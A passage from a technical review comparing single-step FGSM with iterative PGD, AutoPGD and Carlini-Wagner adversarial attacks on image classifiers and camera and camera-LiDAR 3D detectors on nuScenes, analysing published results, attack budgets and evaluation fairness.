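| Inception v3 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 61.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

One step fooled each classifier on more than half the images, and ten steps fooled it on almost all of them. Momentum made no real difference in these white-box tests, where I-FGSM already succeeded almost every time, but it did help in transfer attacks.

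Results from Mądry and colleagues support the first prediction, that single-step and iterative attacks perform almost equally at small budgets. They report that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those from PGD. Carlini and Wagner found something similar for attacks that could aim for any wrong class. The smallest change that made Inception v3 misclassify an image averaged 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both FGSM and the iterative sign method. This is about one pixel level, the size of a single step in their iterative attack, so the first step was usually enough.

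Dong and colleagues found evidence for the second prediction when they varied ε from 1 to 40 on Inception v3. The iterative attacks soon reached 100 per cent success, while FGSM's success rate fell at large ε. They attribute the fall to the linear approximation failing over longer distances.

Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved the same model's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 pixel levels, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32. Beyond that it slowly fell, almost to zero at ε = 128, where the changes are so large that people can't recognise the images either. Single-step damage can therefore rise again at very large budgets because the noise itself hides the content.

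In the one-value example, an attacker with a budget of 1 could gain as much as the iterative attack by taking a single step of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner tested whether adjusting the step length works on real networks by trying FGSM at many lengths and counting a success if any of them produced a chosen wrong class. On Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes, FGSM succeeded for 2 per cent of images and the iterative method for 99 per cent. For most images, changing the length of the single step did not help because its direction was wrong for this harder task.

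### What more steps do not guarantee

PGD follows the slope from wherever it starts, so it can stop at a local maximum. If the earlier example had a second, higher peak at d = −0.8, small steps from zero would still lead to the lower peak at 0.5. To reach the higher peak, PGD would have to start on the other side of the dip between them.

Mądry and colleagues looked for such cases by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at many points that were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but the final losses were very similar. Some of the changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a step along that gradient could not have found them. They concluded that other gradient-only attacks are unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist.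 Their tests covered small-image classifiers, whose losses are simpler than a detector's.

An attack can also fail because the gradient disappears. When a classifier assigns a probability of almost 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel's value does not change, however many steps the attack takes. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 classifier on which 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing its logits by a constant left all its decisions unchanged but restored the gradients, and the same attack then caused many more misclassifications.

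A higher loss does not always mean a lower mAP for detectors. If an attack has already moved a predicted box 5 m from the real car, moving it another 5 m raises the position loss, but the box was already too far away to match the car under any nuScenes threshold. The loss in the position attack by Xie and colleagues also includes errors in heading and speed, which affect NDS but not mAP, because nuScenes matches boxes by their centres. An iterative attack can therefore reach a higher loss than FGSM and still reduce mAP less.

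### The cost of more steps

The computation an attack requires grows with the number of gradients it takes. FGSM takes one per input, PGD10 takes ten, and a 40-step attack takes 40. Random restarts multiply the computation.

Attacking each of the 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set once would take 6,019 gradient computations with FGSM, 60,190 with PGD10 and 240,760 with the 40-step attack. If each computation took one second, FGSM would finish in under two hours, PGD10 in about 17 hours and the 40-step attack in almost three days. Carlini-Wagner attacks can need far more computations. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps for each, or up to 200,000 gradients per attack, although most runs came close to their final result within 1,000 steps.

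Mądry and colleagues measured what the extra computation achieved on two classifiers that they had trained to resist PGD:

| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
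| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

The first gradient caused three quarters of the accuracy loss that 20 gradients caused on CIFAR-10, but only a third of the loss from the strongest attack on MNIST. Later gradients reduce accuracy by less and less, but stopping a test after one would underestimate the MNIST classifier's error rate under attack, giving 4.4 per cent instead of 10.7.

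### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison of FGSM and PGD uses the same model, inputs, loss, norm and perturbation budget for both. If FGSM targets the class labels and PGD targets the box positions, the difference between their results reflects both the change of loss and the extra steps.

The iterative attack must also be able to use its whole budget. FGSM reaches the limit ε in one step, but an iterative attack can move a value by at most the step size times the number of steps. If this product is smaller than ε, the iterative attack has a smaller effective budget than FGSM, even though both have the same ε. The table shows the settings in several studies. MNIST budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others are in pixel levels.

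| Attack | Budget ε | Step size × steps | Distance available ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 8 | 1 × 10 | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 × 10 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 × 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 × 7 | 1.75 |
| Xie and colleagues, PGD with 10 steps | 5 | 0.1 × 10 | 0.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, PGD with 50 steps | 5 | 0.1 × 50 | 1 |
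| Xie and colleagues, AutoPGD | 5 | 1 × 10 at first | Up to 2 |

A ratio of 1 is enough if the attack starts from the original image. After a random start, a value at −ε must travel 2ε to reach the opposite limit, so a higher ratio is safer. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss often levels off after a few steps of PGD, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

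Xie and colleagues ran PGD with 1 to 50 steps and treated the number of steps as the severity of the attack. After the initial random noise, their ten-step version can change each pixel by only one level, a fifth of what FGSM may use at ε = 5. PGD needs about 50 steps to cover the full budget, so their averages over all step counts understate the damage it can do at this budget. Their AutoPGD attack starts with steps of one level, a tenth of the size that Croce and Hein recommend. Ten of these steps can still cover the full budget, so AutoPGD is a better match for FGSM at ε = 5 than the averaged PGD results.

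## Experiments at equal budgets on camera and camera-LiDAR detectors

Zhu and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD10 under nearly identical conditions on five camera-only detectors and two fusion detectors (TransFusion and BEVFusion, which also use LiDAR). Both attacks were white-box and changed only the camera images to raise the detector's training loss. They tested every detector at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels.

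They chose detectors of similar size, from 37 to 60 million parameters, because larger models tend to be more robust. They compared detectors in groups with related designs and similar training. The counterpart without BEV is FCOS3D for BEVDet and BEVDepth, DETR3D for BEVFormer, and TransFusion for BEVFusion.

The table gives the mAP that remained at three of the seven budgets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

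| Detector | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD10, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD10, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 17.9 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
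| TransFusion | 67.2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 28.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 48.1 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 7.5 |

At ε = 0.1, the two attacks did almost the same damage, with results differing by 2.0 points for DETR3D and at most 0.7 for the other six detectors. BEVFormer lost more than half its mAP to a single FGSM step of 0.1 pixel levels. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round such a change away. The results at the smallest budgets therefore indicate how sensitive a detector is to very small changes in the original image, but an attacker who can only edit image files could not reproduce them.

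At ε = 1 (one pixel level), PGD10 left four of the five camera-only detectors with an mAP below 4. For all seven detectors, PGD10 did more damage at this budget than FGSM did at any budget up to 8, although the margin for BEVDet was only 0.1 points. For DETR3D, BEVFormer and both fusion detectors, PGD10 at ε = 0.5 already did more damage than FGSM did at any tested budget. Testing with FGSM alone, even at all seven budgets, would therefore underestimate the damage possible within one pixel level.

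### How much of the damage one step does

The table gives the share of iterative damage, which is the mAP lost to FGSM as a percentage of the mAP lost to PGD10 at the same budget. For BEVFormer at ε = 1, FGSM removed 30.7 points and PGD10 removed 35.4, so the share is 87 per cent. The shares are calculated from the scores that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Detector | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
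|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 89 | 80 | 67 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 56 |
| BEVDet | 94 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| BEVDepth | 95 | 89 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| DETR3D | 87 | 79 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 71 | 65 |
| BEVFormer | 98 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 83 |
| TransFusion | 93 | 83 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| BEVFusion | 102 | 89 | 68 | 54 | 45 | 38 | 29 |

The shares at ε = 0.1 are less precise for the fusion detectors because their scores fell so little. A difference of 0.1 points in one score changes TransFusion's share by three or four percentage points. BEVFusion's 102 per cent comes from a difference of 0.1 points, so the two attacks were practically equal.

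All seven shares are high at small budgets, as the curvature argument predicts, but they diverge as the budget grows. At ε = 8, one step still does more than four fifths of the damage to the three camera-only detectors with a BEV map, compared with a little over half for FCOS3D and less than a sixth for TransFusion.

The shares are high partly because mAP can't fall below zero. PGD10 had already reduced BEVDet's mAP to 1.8 at ε = 2, so a larger budget could barely lower it further. A share of 89 per cent can also hide a large relative difference in the remaining mAP. At ε = 8, BEVDet's mAP was 3.4 under FGSM and 0.2 under PGD10, a 17-fold difference.

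The camera-only detectors' shares at ε = 8 are lower when measured in NDS: 77 per cent for BEVDet, 69 for BEVFormer, 48 for DETR3D and 43 for FCOS3D. PGD10 reduced the box-quality part of NDS much more than FGSM did. For each of the two fusion detectors, the share is almost the same by either measure (15 and 28 per cent in NDS).

An iterative attack stronger than PGD10 might do more damage, which would lower FGSM's share of the worst-case damage. But no attack can remove more than the whole clean mAP, so that share can't be lower than the fraction of clean mAP that FGSM removes. At ε = 1, FGSM removed 83 per cent of BEVFormer's clean mAP, so its share of the damage from the strongest possible attack must lie between 83 and 87 per cent. The range is 43 to 63 per cent for FCOS3D and 9 to 34 per cent for TransFusion. One step therefore estimates the worst case fairly well for BEVFormer but poorly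 for TransFusion.

### What an FGSM test misses in fusion detectors

When FGSM perturbed the images at ε = 8, the fusion detectors TransFusion and BEVFusion kept 91 and 74 per cent of their clean mAP, compared with 47 per cent for FCOS3D, the best of the camera-only detectors. Judged by FGSM alone, the fusion detectors seem well protected against changes to their images, probably because the LiDAR makes up for most of the attack's effect on the cameras.

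At the same budget, PGD10 left TransFusion with 42 per cent of its clean mAP and BEVFusion with 11 per cent. The attack changed only the camera images, so BEVFusion lost almost nine tenths of its mAP with its LiDAR data intact. FGSM is also misleading about the effect of a larger budget. Between ε = 1 and ε = 8, BEVFusion's mAP rose slightly under FGSM, from 48.1 to 50.6, but fell from 30.7 to 7.5 under PGD10.

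Zhu and colleagues conclude that fusion detectors are more robust to image perturbations than camera-only ones. As an example, they cite FGSM at ε = 8, which lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 10.0 and BEVFormer's by 30.6, about three times as much. PGD10 lowered them by 35.3 and 44.3, so BEVFormer lost only about a quarter more than BEVFusion. The conclusion still holds, because both fusion detectors kept a larger share of their clean mAP under PGD10 than any camera-only detector did, but the advantage is much smaller than in the FGSM example.

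The researchers attribute BEVFusion's greater vulnerability to its use of the images before it makes any proposals, whereas TransFusion uses them only afterwards. This doesn't explain why one step does so little damage to either detector. At ε = 0.1, one step is nearly as effective as ten. At ε = 1, the later steps make damaging changes that the first gradient did not indicate, and they account for two thirds of TransFusion's drop in score. The LiDAR data may keep the boxes in place until the image features have changed substantially. If so, the gradient at the clean image would give little information about how to remove the boxes. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

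Zhu and colleagues also used PGD10 to attack images and point clouds together, testing every combination of four budgets per sensor. BEVFusion did better than TransFusion when the attack changed only the point cloud, but worse when it changed only the images, and it tended to do worse when both changed. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat these tests with FGSM, so it is unknown how much of PGD10's damage a single step would cause when both sensors are attacked. Yang (2025), in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports almost complete success whenever an attack perturbs every sensor that a detector uses. A fusion detector can therefore score lower than it does under even a strong attack on images alone.

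### When a larger step does less damage

A single-step attack can get weaker as its budget grows, and this happened with four of the seven detectors. They recovered some of their mAP as the FGSM budget increased from 2 to 8:

| Detector | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD10, ε = 2 | PGD10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 9.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
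| TransFusion | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 28.3 |
| BEVFusion | 46.2 | 46.9 | 50.6 | 19.1 | 7.5 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise to a highly non-linear loss, which can keep a large step from crossing the decision boundary. Dong and colleagues saw the same effect on an image classifier. Under PGD10, the only increase was negligible, from 28.2 to 28.3 for TransFusion between ε = 4 and ε = 8.

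The explanation is plausible, but the published results include only mAP and NDS, not the loss. The loss may have kept rising while detection improved, because a training loss also penalises errors that don't affect mAP. Recording the loss at each budget would settle the question.

All four detectors in the table contain transformer blocks, while the three whose mAP kept falling (FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth) are purely convolutional. Seven detectors are too few to establish that transformer blocks cause the difference, especially as the models also differ in image resolution and training.

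FGSM's weakness comes only partly from taking too long a step. If an attacker with a budget of 8 can choose the most damaging of the seven step lengths for each detector, FGSM's damage as a share of the iterative attack's rises from 65 to 73 per cent on DETR3D, from 29 to 37 per cent on BEVFusion, and from 15 to 17 per cent on TransFusion. Most of the shortfall remains, so the direction of the single step must matter more than its length. An attacker who chose the best length for each frame would do somewhat better, but we can't calculate how much better from the published averages.

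### Which detector is the most robust?

Developers may use an attack to choose between detectors, so it matters whether FGSM and PGD10 rank them in the same order. On clean images, the camera-only detectors rank by mAP in the order BEVFormer, DETR3D, BEVDepth, FCOS3D and BEVDet. The table gives their scores at ε = 1, with ranks in brackets.

| Detector | mAP, FGSM | mAP, PGD10 | NDS, FGSM | NDS, PGD10 |
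|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 16.9 (1) | 9.3 (1) | 27.0 (1) | 19.1 (1) |
| DETR3D | 10.4 (2) | 1.8 (4) | 22.7 (2) | 15.9 (2) |
| BEVDepth | 7.9 (3) | 3.7 (2) | 17.7 (3) | 7.0 (4) |
| BEVFormer | 6.3 (4) | 1.6 (5) | 17.0 (4) | 11.7 (3) |
| BEVDet | 6.1 (5) | 3.3 (3) | 14.0 (5) | 6.8 (5) |

FCOS3D is the second weakest detector on clean images but ranks first in every column. It also has the highest mAP of the five under both attacks at each of the other six budgets. The order of the other four depends on the attack. By mAP, DETR3D is second under FGSM but fourth under PGD10, behind BEVDepth and BEVDet.

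The scores at the bottom of the PGD10 column are so close to zero that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But DETR3D also falls in rank at smaller budgets, where more mAP remains. At ε = 0.5, it had 12.4 mAP under FGSM, ahead of BEVDepth's 10.9, but only 4.7 under PGD10, behind BEVDepth's 7.0.

DETR3D ranks second by NDS under both attacks, and only BEVFormer and BEVDepth swap places. DETR3D ranks second because of its box quality, which after PGD10 contributed about 15 points to its NDS but only about 5 to BEVDepth's. For a developer who cares most about whether the car detects objects at all, the PGD10 results suggest choosing BEVDepth over DETR3D, but the FGSM results suggest the opposite.

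The choice of attack also affects the paper's main finding about BEV detectors, that they are less robust to adversarial perturbations than detectors without a BEV map. At ε = 1, this holds for mAP within all three comparison groups under both attacks, but DETR3D's lead over BEVFormer shrinks from 4.1 points under FGSM to 0.2 under PGD10. The finding doesn't always hold across groups, since BEVDet and BEVDepth both have a BEV map and did better than DETR3D under PGD10. The results therefore support the finding for related designs, but not as a general rule.

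The paper's main text mistakenly gives BEVFormer an mAP of 6.3 "with PGD at ε = 1". In the full results, 6.3 is the FGSM score, and the PGD10 score is 1.6, about a quarter of that. The text also calls 6.3 one of the lowest scores among the camera-only detectors, which fits the FGSM results, where only BEVDet scored lower.

### Limits of the comparison

Zhu and colleagues state the number of PGD steps but not the step size, so it is unclear whether PGD10 could use its whole budget. They also report no random restarts. PGD10's damage to BEVFusion kept growing up to ε = 8, which suggests that the attack was still using the larger budget. TransFusion's mAP levelled off at about 28 from ε = 4 onwards. Image perturbations may not be able to do more damage to a detector that takes its proposals from LiDAR, or ten steps may have been too few to find perturbations that do. A run with 50 or 100 steps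 and several random starts would help distinguish between these explanations.

A stronger iterative attack could only lower the shares calculated above. These shares are most uncertain for the fusion detectors and FCOS3D at medium budgets, where mAP was still substantial under PGD10. The scores also include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences between detectors may not be reliable.

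BEVDet and BEVDepth normally take smaller input images than the other detectors, at 704 × 256 pixels. To check whether this affected the comparison, the researchers retrained both at 1408 × 512 and attacked them with PGD10. At ε = 1, the larger images raised BEVDet's NDS from 6.8 to 10.8 and BEVDepth's from 7.0 to 11.0. Both remained well below FCOS3D's 19.1, so resolution doesn't explain why they did worse.

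The same test gives weak evidence for the theory that more input values make an attack stronger. The larger images have four times as many pixels. At ε = 0.1, BEVDet lost 14.3 points of NDS with the larger images and 11.0 with the smaller ones, while BEVDepth lost 12.7 and 10.6. However, the models with larger images started from higher clean scores, and retraining changed the models as well as the number of pixels. At ε = 1, the losses were nearly the same at both resolutions.

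All seven detectors date from 2021 or 2022. The share of iterative damage varies widely among them, so it could also be different for a newer design.

### Later studies

Much of the later work on these detectors tests other kinds of attack. *SABER* (2025) places designed 3D objects in the scene, 0.1 metres from a rear corner of a vehicle, and measures how often BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer then miss vehicles. *AdvMTO* (2026) also inserts objects, at 919 positions in 436 nuScenes scenes, and counts an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in a traffic cone falls below 0.3. Zhou and colleagues blurred or distorted the camera images fed to camera-radar detectors, without using gradients. They found that moderate changes to the images severely degraded detection, while changes to the radar points had little effect. These attacks are closer to what someone could do on a real road,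 but none of the studies compares one gradient step with several under the same pixel budget.

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks on FCOS3D and PGD-Det, using nuScenes and a budget of 5 pixel levels. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses both attacks to test a method that repairs damaged BEV features. For the unprotected detectors, it reports the average NDS over budgets of 1, 2 and 4 pixel levels, with 5, 10 and 15 PGD steps respectively. In the table, the shares and the averages for Zhu and colleagues are calculated from the published scores.

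| Study | Detector | Budget | Measure | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Share of iterative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | FCOS3D | 4 | mAP | 29.8 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 57% |
| Li and colleagues | FCOS3D | 5 | mAP | 29.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 83% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD-Det | 5 | mAP | 31.7 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 189% |
| Zhu and colleagues | BEVFormer | 1, 2 and 4 | NDS | 47.9 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 80% |
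| Zhuo and colleagues | BEVFormer | 1, 2 and 4 | NDS | 51.8 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | BEVFusion | 1, 2 and 4 | NDS | 71.4 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 44% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | BEVFusion | 1, 2 and 4 | NDS | 70.9 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 94% |

The two results for FCOS3D start from the same clean mAP and use similar budgets, but the shares are 57 and 83 per cent. FGSM did more damage in Li and colleagues' later study than in Zhu and colleagues', and PGD did less. FGSM has few settings apart from the budget, so the difference in its results probably comes from the loss or from how each team applied the attack. For example, Li and colleagues mention adding Gaussian noise to the images at the start, which would increase the damage if they also did this for FGSM.

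Their result for PGD-Det looks like a failed iterative attack. Single-step FGSM removed 23.0 points of mAP, while ten-step PGD removed only 12.1. A third attack, an iterative one based on the Carlini-Wagner method, reduced the same detector's mAP to 2.7, so PGD-Det is not resistant to iterative attacks in general. Li and colleagues noticed the weak result and varied the number of PGD steps. The damage grew with the number of steps, which suggests that ten steps had not used up the budget. They do not give their step size, but it may have been too small, as in the ten-step test by Xie and colleagues. If a tester finds that PGD does less damage than FGSM at the same large budget, the first thing to check is the PGD settings.

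The attacks by Zhuo and colleagues don't have this problem, because their PGD steps add up to 1.5 to 3.75 times the budget. Their shares are still much higher than those from the earlier study. The difference is greatest for BEVFusion, where the share is 94 per cent compared with 44 in the earlier study.

One possible reason is that the losses the paper describes are meant for segmentation, the task of marking which parts of the BEV map contain vehicles. An attack that optimises such a loss more thoroughly may gain little against 3D boxes. The PGD loss also has an extra term that encourages false detections outside vehicles, so FGSM and PGD differ in more than the number of steps. But a mismatch between loss and task can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM also did between 90 and 97 per cent of PGD's damage in the segmentation tests, where the loss fit the task.

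Another reason for caution is that BEVFusion's NDS was close to 52 under almost every disturbance Zhuo and colleagues tried. It was 52.2 under FGSM, 52.2 when they only brightened the images and 52.4 when they blacked out some of the cameras. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a brightness change left BEVFusion's NDS at 70.4. The version that Zhuo and colleagues tested apparently lost about 18 points whenever anything degraded its images. The small gap they found between FGSM and PGD is therefore weak evidence that one step is enough to test a fusion detector.

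## Experiments that attack class labels and box positions separately

Zhu and colleagues raised each detector's whole training loss, so one cannot tell from their scores whether a detector misclassified objects or misplaced their boxes. Xie and colleagues attacked class labels and box positions separately. The first version of their paper, from January 2023, used PGD to attack individual pixels. The revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2024, added FGSM, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on up to five detectors. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so an mAP of 0.14 corresponds to 14 in the results of Zhu and colleagues.

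### The two losses

The attack first matches predictions to real objects if their centres are closer than a set threshold on the ground plane, as in nuScenes scoring. Both losses are averages over the N objects in the image.

The class attack raises the cross-entropy, which grows as the detector becomes less confident in the true class:

L_class = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ log fⱼ(x′, tᵢ).

Here fⱼ(x′, tᵢ) is the confidence that object tᵢ belongs to class j, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. This is the standard form of cross-entropy, the loss named in the paper's text. The paper's own formula uses slightly different symbols and leaves one of them undefined. The attack can raise the loss by shifting confidence to any wrong class. If it lowers a car's confidence score for "car" from 0.9 to 0.2, that object's loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61.

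The position attack raises the errors in position, heading and speed:

L_position = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖₁ + ‖hᵢ′ − hᵢ‖₁ + ‖vᵢ′ − vᵢ‖₁).

The letters p, h and v stand for position, heading and velocity, and the prime marks the predicted value. If a box is 1 m too far forward and 0.5 m too far left, with a heading error of 0.2 radians and a speed error of 0.3 metres per second, the object contributes 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2. The sum therefore gives equal weight to a metre, a radian and a metre per second, and it leaves out the size of the box.

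Neither loss directly rewards false boxes on empty road, because those boxes match no object. An iterative attack also stops once no prediction matches an object, even if it has steps left.

### One step against ten

The table compares FGSM on class labels with ten steps of AutoPGD.

| Detector | mAP, FGSM | mAP, AutoPGD | NDS, FGSM | NDS, AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.1406 | 0.0522 | 0.2259 | 0.1373 |
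| PETR | 0.0710 | 0.0094 | 0.1501 | 0.0880 |
| BEVDet | 0.0603 | 0.0203 | 0.1427 | 0.0766 |
| FCOS3D | 0.1104 | 0.0507 | 0.1712 | 0.1562 |
| PGD-Det | 0.0865 | 0.0544 | 0.1848 | 0.1700 |

AutoPGD reduced mAP and NDS more than FGSM did for all five detectors. PETR's mAP under AutoPGD was only about an eighth of its mAP under FGSM, while PGD-Det's was almost two thirds. DETR3D had the highest mAP by a clear margin under FGSM, but under AutoPGD it was level with FCOS3D and PGD-Det, and it fell from first to third in NDS. DETR3D also dropped in the mAP ranking when Zhu and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD10.

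FGSM's share of AutoPGD's damage is harder to calculate because Xie and colleagues published no clean scores for nuScenes-mini. On the full validation set, these detectors' clean mAP ranged from about 0.30 to 0.40. If we assume that clean mAP on nuScenes-mini was between 0.25 and 0.45, FGSM did 55 to 78 per cent of AutoPGD's damage to DETR3D, 70 to 85 per cent to FCOS3D, 74 to 86 per cent to PETR, 83 to 91 per cent to BEVDet and 84 to 92 per cent to PGD-Det. FGSM did more than half of AutoPGD's damage in every case, but these ranges are too wide to rank the detectors.

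The comparison is less certain because the appendix with the FGSM results omits the budget, although the general setup for pixel attacks uses ε = 5. A different budget would probably not close the gap for DETR3D. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, its mAP under FGSM varied by less than 3 points between ε = 1 and ε = 8, whereas FGSM and AutoPGD differ by almost 9 points here.

The paper also doesn't say whether AutoPGD attacked class labels or positions. If it attacked positions, the table compares attacks that used different losses. Whichever loss it used, AutoPGD left every detector with a lower mAP than FGSM did with either loss.

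### Why the averaged PGD scores are not comparable with FGSM

The paper's main results are averages for each detector over 14 PGD runs of between 1 and 50 steps. Each step changes a pixel by only 0.1 levels, so the averages combine very weak attacks with strong ones.

Suppose PGD lowers a detector's mAP to 0.30 after 1 step, 0.15 after 5, 0.01 after 20 and zero after 50, an average of 0.115. If FGSM lowers the same detector's mAP to 0.10, FGSM looks stronger by that average, although 20 steps of PGD do far more damage.

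This explains why FGSM appears stronger than PGD against PGD-Det, whose mAP was 0.0865 under FGSM but averaged 0.0947 over the PGD runs on class labels. The first version of the paper reports that nearly all mAP values fell to zero within 20 steps of the class attack. The average hides this drop, so the two numbers are not evidence that a single step is stronger.

For PETR, even the direction of the difference is unclear, because the appendix does not identify which version it used for FGSM. The paper tests two versions, with average mAPs of 0.0559 and 0.0883, and the FGSM score of 0.0710 lies between them. The appendix also does not identify which of the three BEVDet versions or two DETR3D versions it used, but every version's average is below that detector's FGSM score.

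The averages are more useful for comparing detectors, or class attacks with position attacks, because each comparison uses the same range of steps. They still give a lot of weight to very small changes, so a detector can score well even if it fails completely after resisting the first few steps.

General conclusions from these experiments can also depend on interpretation. In the first version of their paper, Xie and colleagues concluded that detectors without depth estimation were not more robust than those with it. In the revised version, they write that detectors without it have the potential to be more robust, although the averages are the same. DETR3D does well in both versions and PETR does worse, so the data support claims about particular detectors better than claims about the whole group.

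### Class labels or box positions?

With one step, the class attack was stronger on some detectors and the position attack on others:

| Detector | mAP, class attack | mAP, position attack | NDS, class attack | NDS, position attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.1406 | 0.2095 | 0.2259 | 0.2441 |
| PETR | 0.0710 | 0.1273 | 0.1501 | 0.1778 |
| BEVDet | 0.0603 | 0.1249 | 0.1427 | 0.1675 |
| FCOS3D | 0.1104 | 0.0942 | 0.1712 | 0.1583 |
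| PGD-Det | 0.0865 | 0.0960 | 0.1848 | 0.1606 |

The class attack did more damage to DETR3D, PETR and BEVDet by both measures. BEVDet kept twice as much mAP under the position attack as under the class attack. The position attack did more damage to FCOS3D by both measures. Which attack did more damage to PGD-Det depends on the measure, and the difference in mAP is only about 0.01.

The scoring rules may explain part of the class attack's advantage. If an attack changes a car's label to "truck", the detector is scored as missing the car and adding a false truck, however accurate the box's position is. A box that moves by 1.5 m still counts as correct at two of the four nuScenes distance thresholds, so a position attack has to move it much farther to make it count as wrong at all four.

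FCOS3D and PGD-Det may be more sensitive to position attacks because they infer depth from a single image. At 40 m, a depth error of 5 per cent moves the box by 2 m, so small depth errors can push distant boxes beyond most of the matching thresholds.

The position attack did not reliably increase the measured position error. For DETR3D, this error was 0.88 m under the position attack and 0.91 m under the class attack. The position error covers only boxes still within 2 m of a real object, so it leaves out the boxes that the attack moved furthest. The speed error covers the same boxes but has no upper limit, and it was higher under the position attack for all five detectors.

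Xie and colleagues conclude that attacks on class labels generally do more harm than attacks on box positions. Their PGD results support this when harm is measured by mAP, with the class attack stronger on 13 of 17 detector versions. The exceptions were FCOS3D, PGD-Det, one version of PETR and a small BEVFormer. The class attack was stronger on only 8 versions when measured by NDS, which also counts the heading and speed errors that the position attack raises.

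The researchers also placed adversarial patches at the centre of each object, and the patch size depended on the object's size in the image. With these patches, the class attack did more damage to all 17 versions, including FCOS3D and PGD-Det, by both measures. The greater sensitivity of those two detectors to position attacks may therefore depend on changes outside the patch area. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the patch attacks also used larger steps and didn't limit each pixel to a small change.

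Small differences in any of these results are hard to interpret with confidence. The nuScenes-mini evaluation set has 484 images, covering about 80 moments with six cameras each, while the full validation set covers 6,019 moments. A few objects can noticeably change the AP of a rare class, and mAP weights all classes equally. The researchers used the same random seed throughout and did not report how much results varied between repeated runs.

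### How close is Carlini-Wagner to FGSM?

Xie and colleagues' individual results vary too much to support their description of the Carlini-Wagner attack as close to FGSM in effectiveness. The table gives the mAP for the four detectors on which they ran both attacks.

| Detector | FGSM, class | Carlini-Wagner, class | FGSM, position | Carlini-Wagner, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.1406 | 0.2030 | 0.2095 | 0.1461 |
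| PETR | 0.0710 | 0.1167 | 0.1273 | 0.0870 |
| FCOS3D | 0.1104 | 0.0730 | 0.0942 | 0.0632 |
| PGD-Det | 0.0865 | 0.0924 | 0.0960 | 0.0761 |

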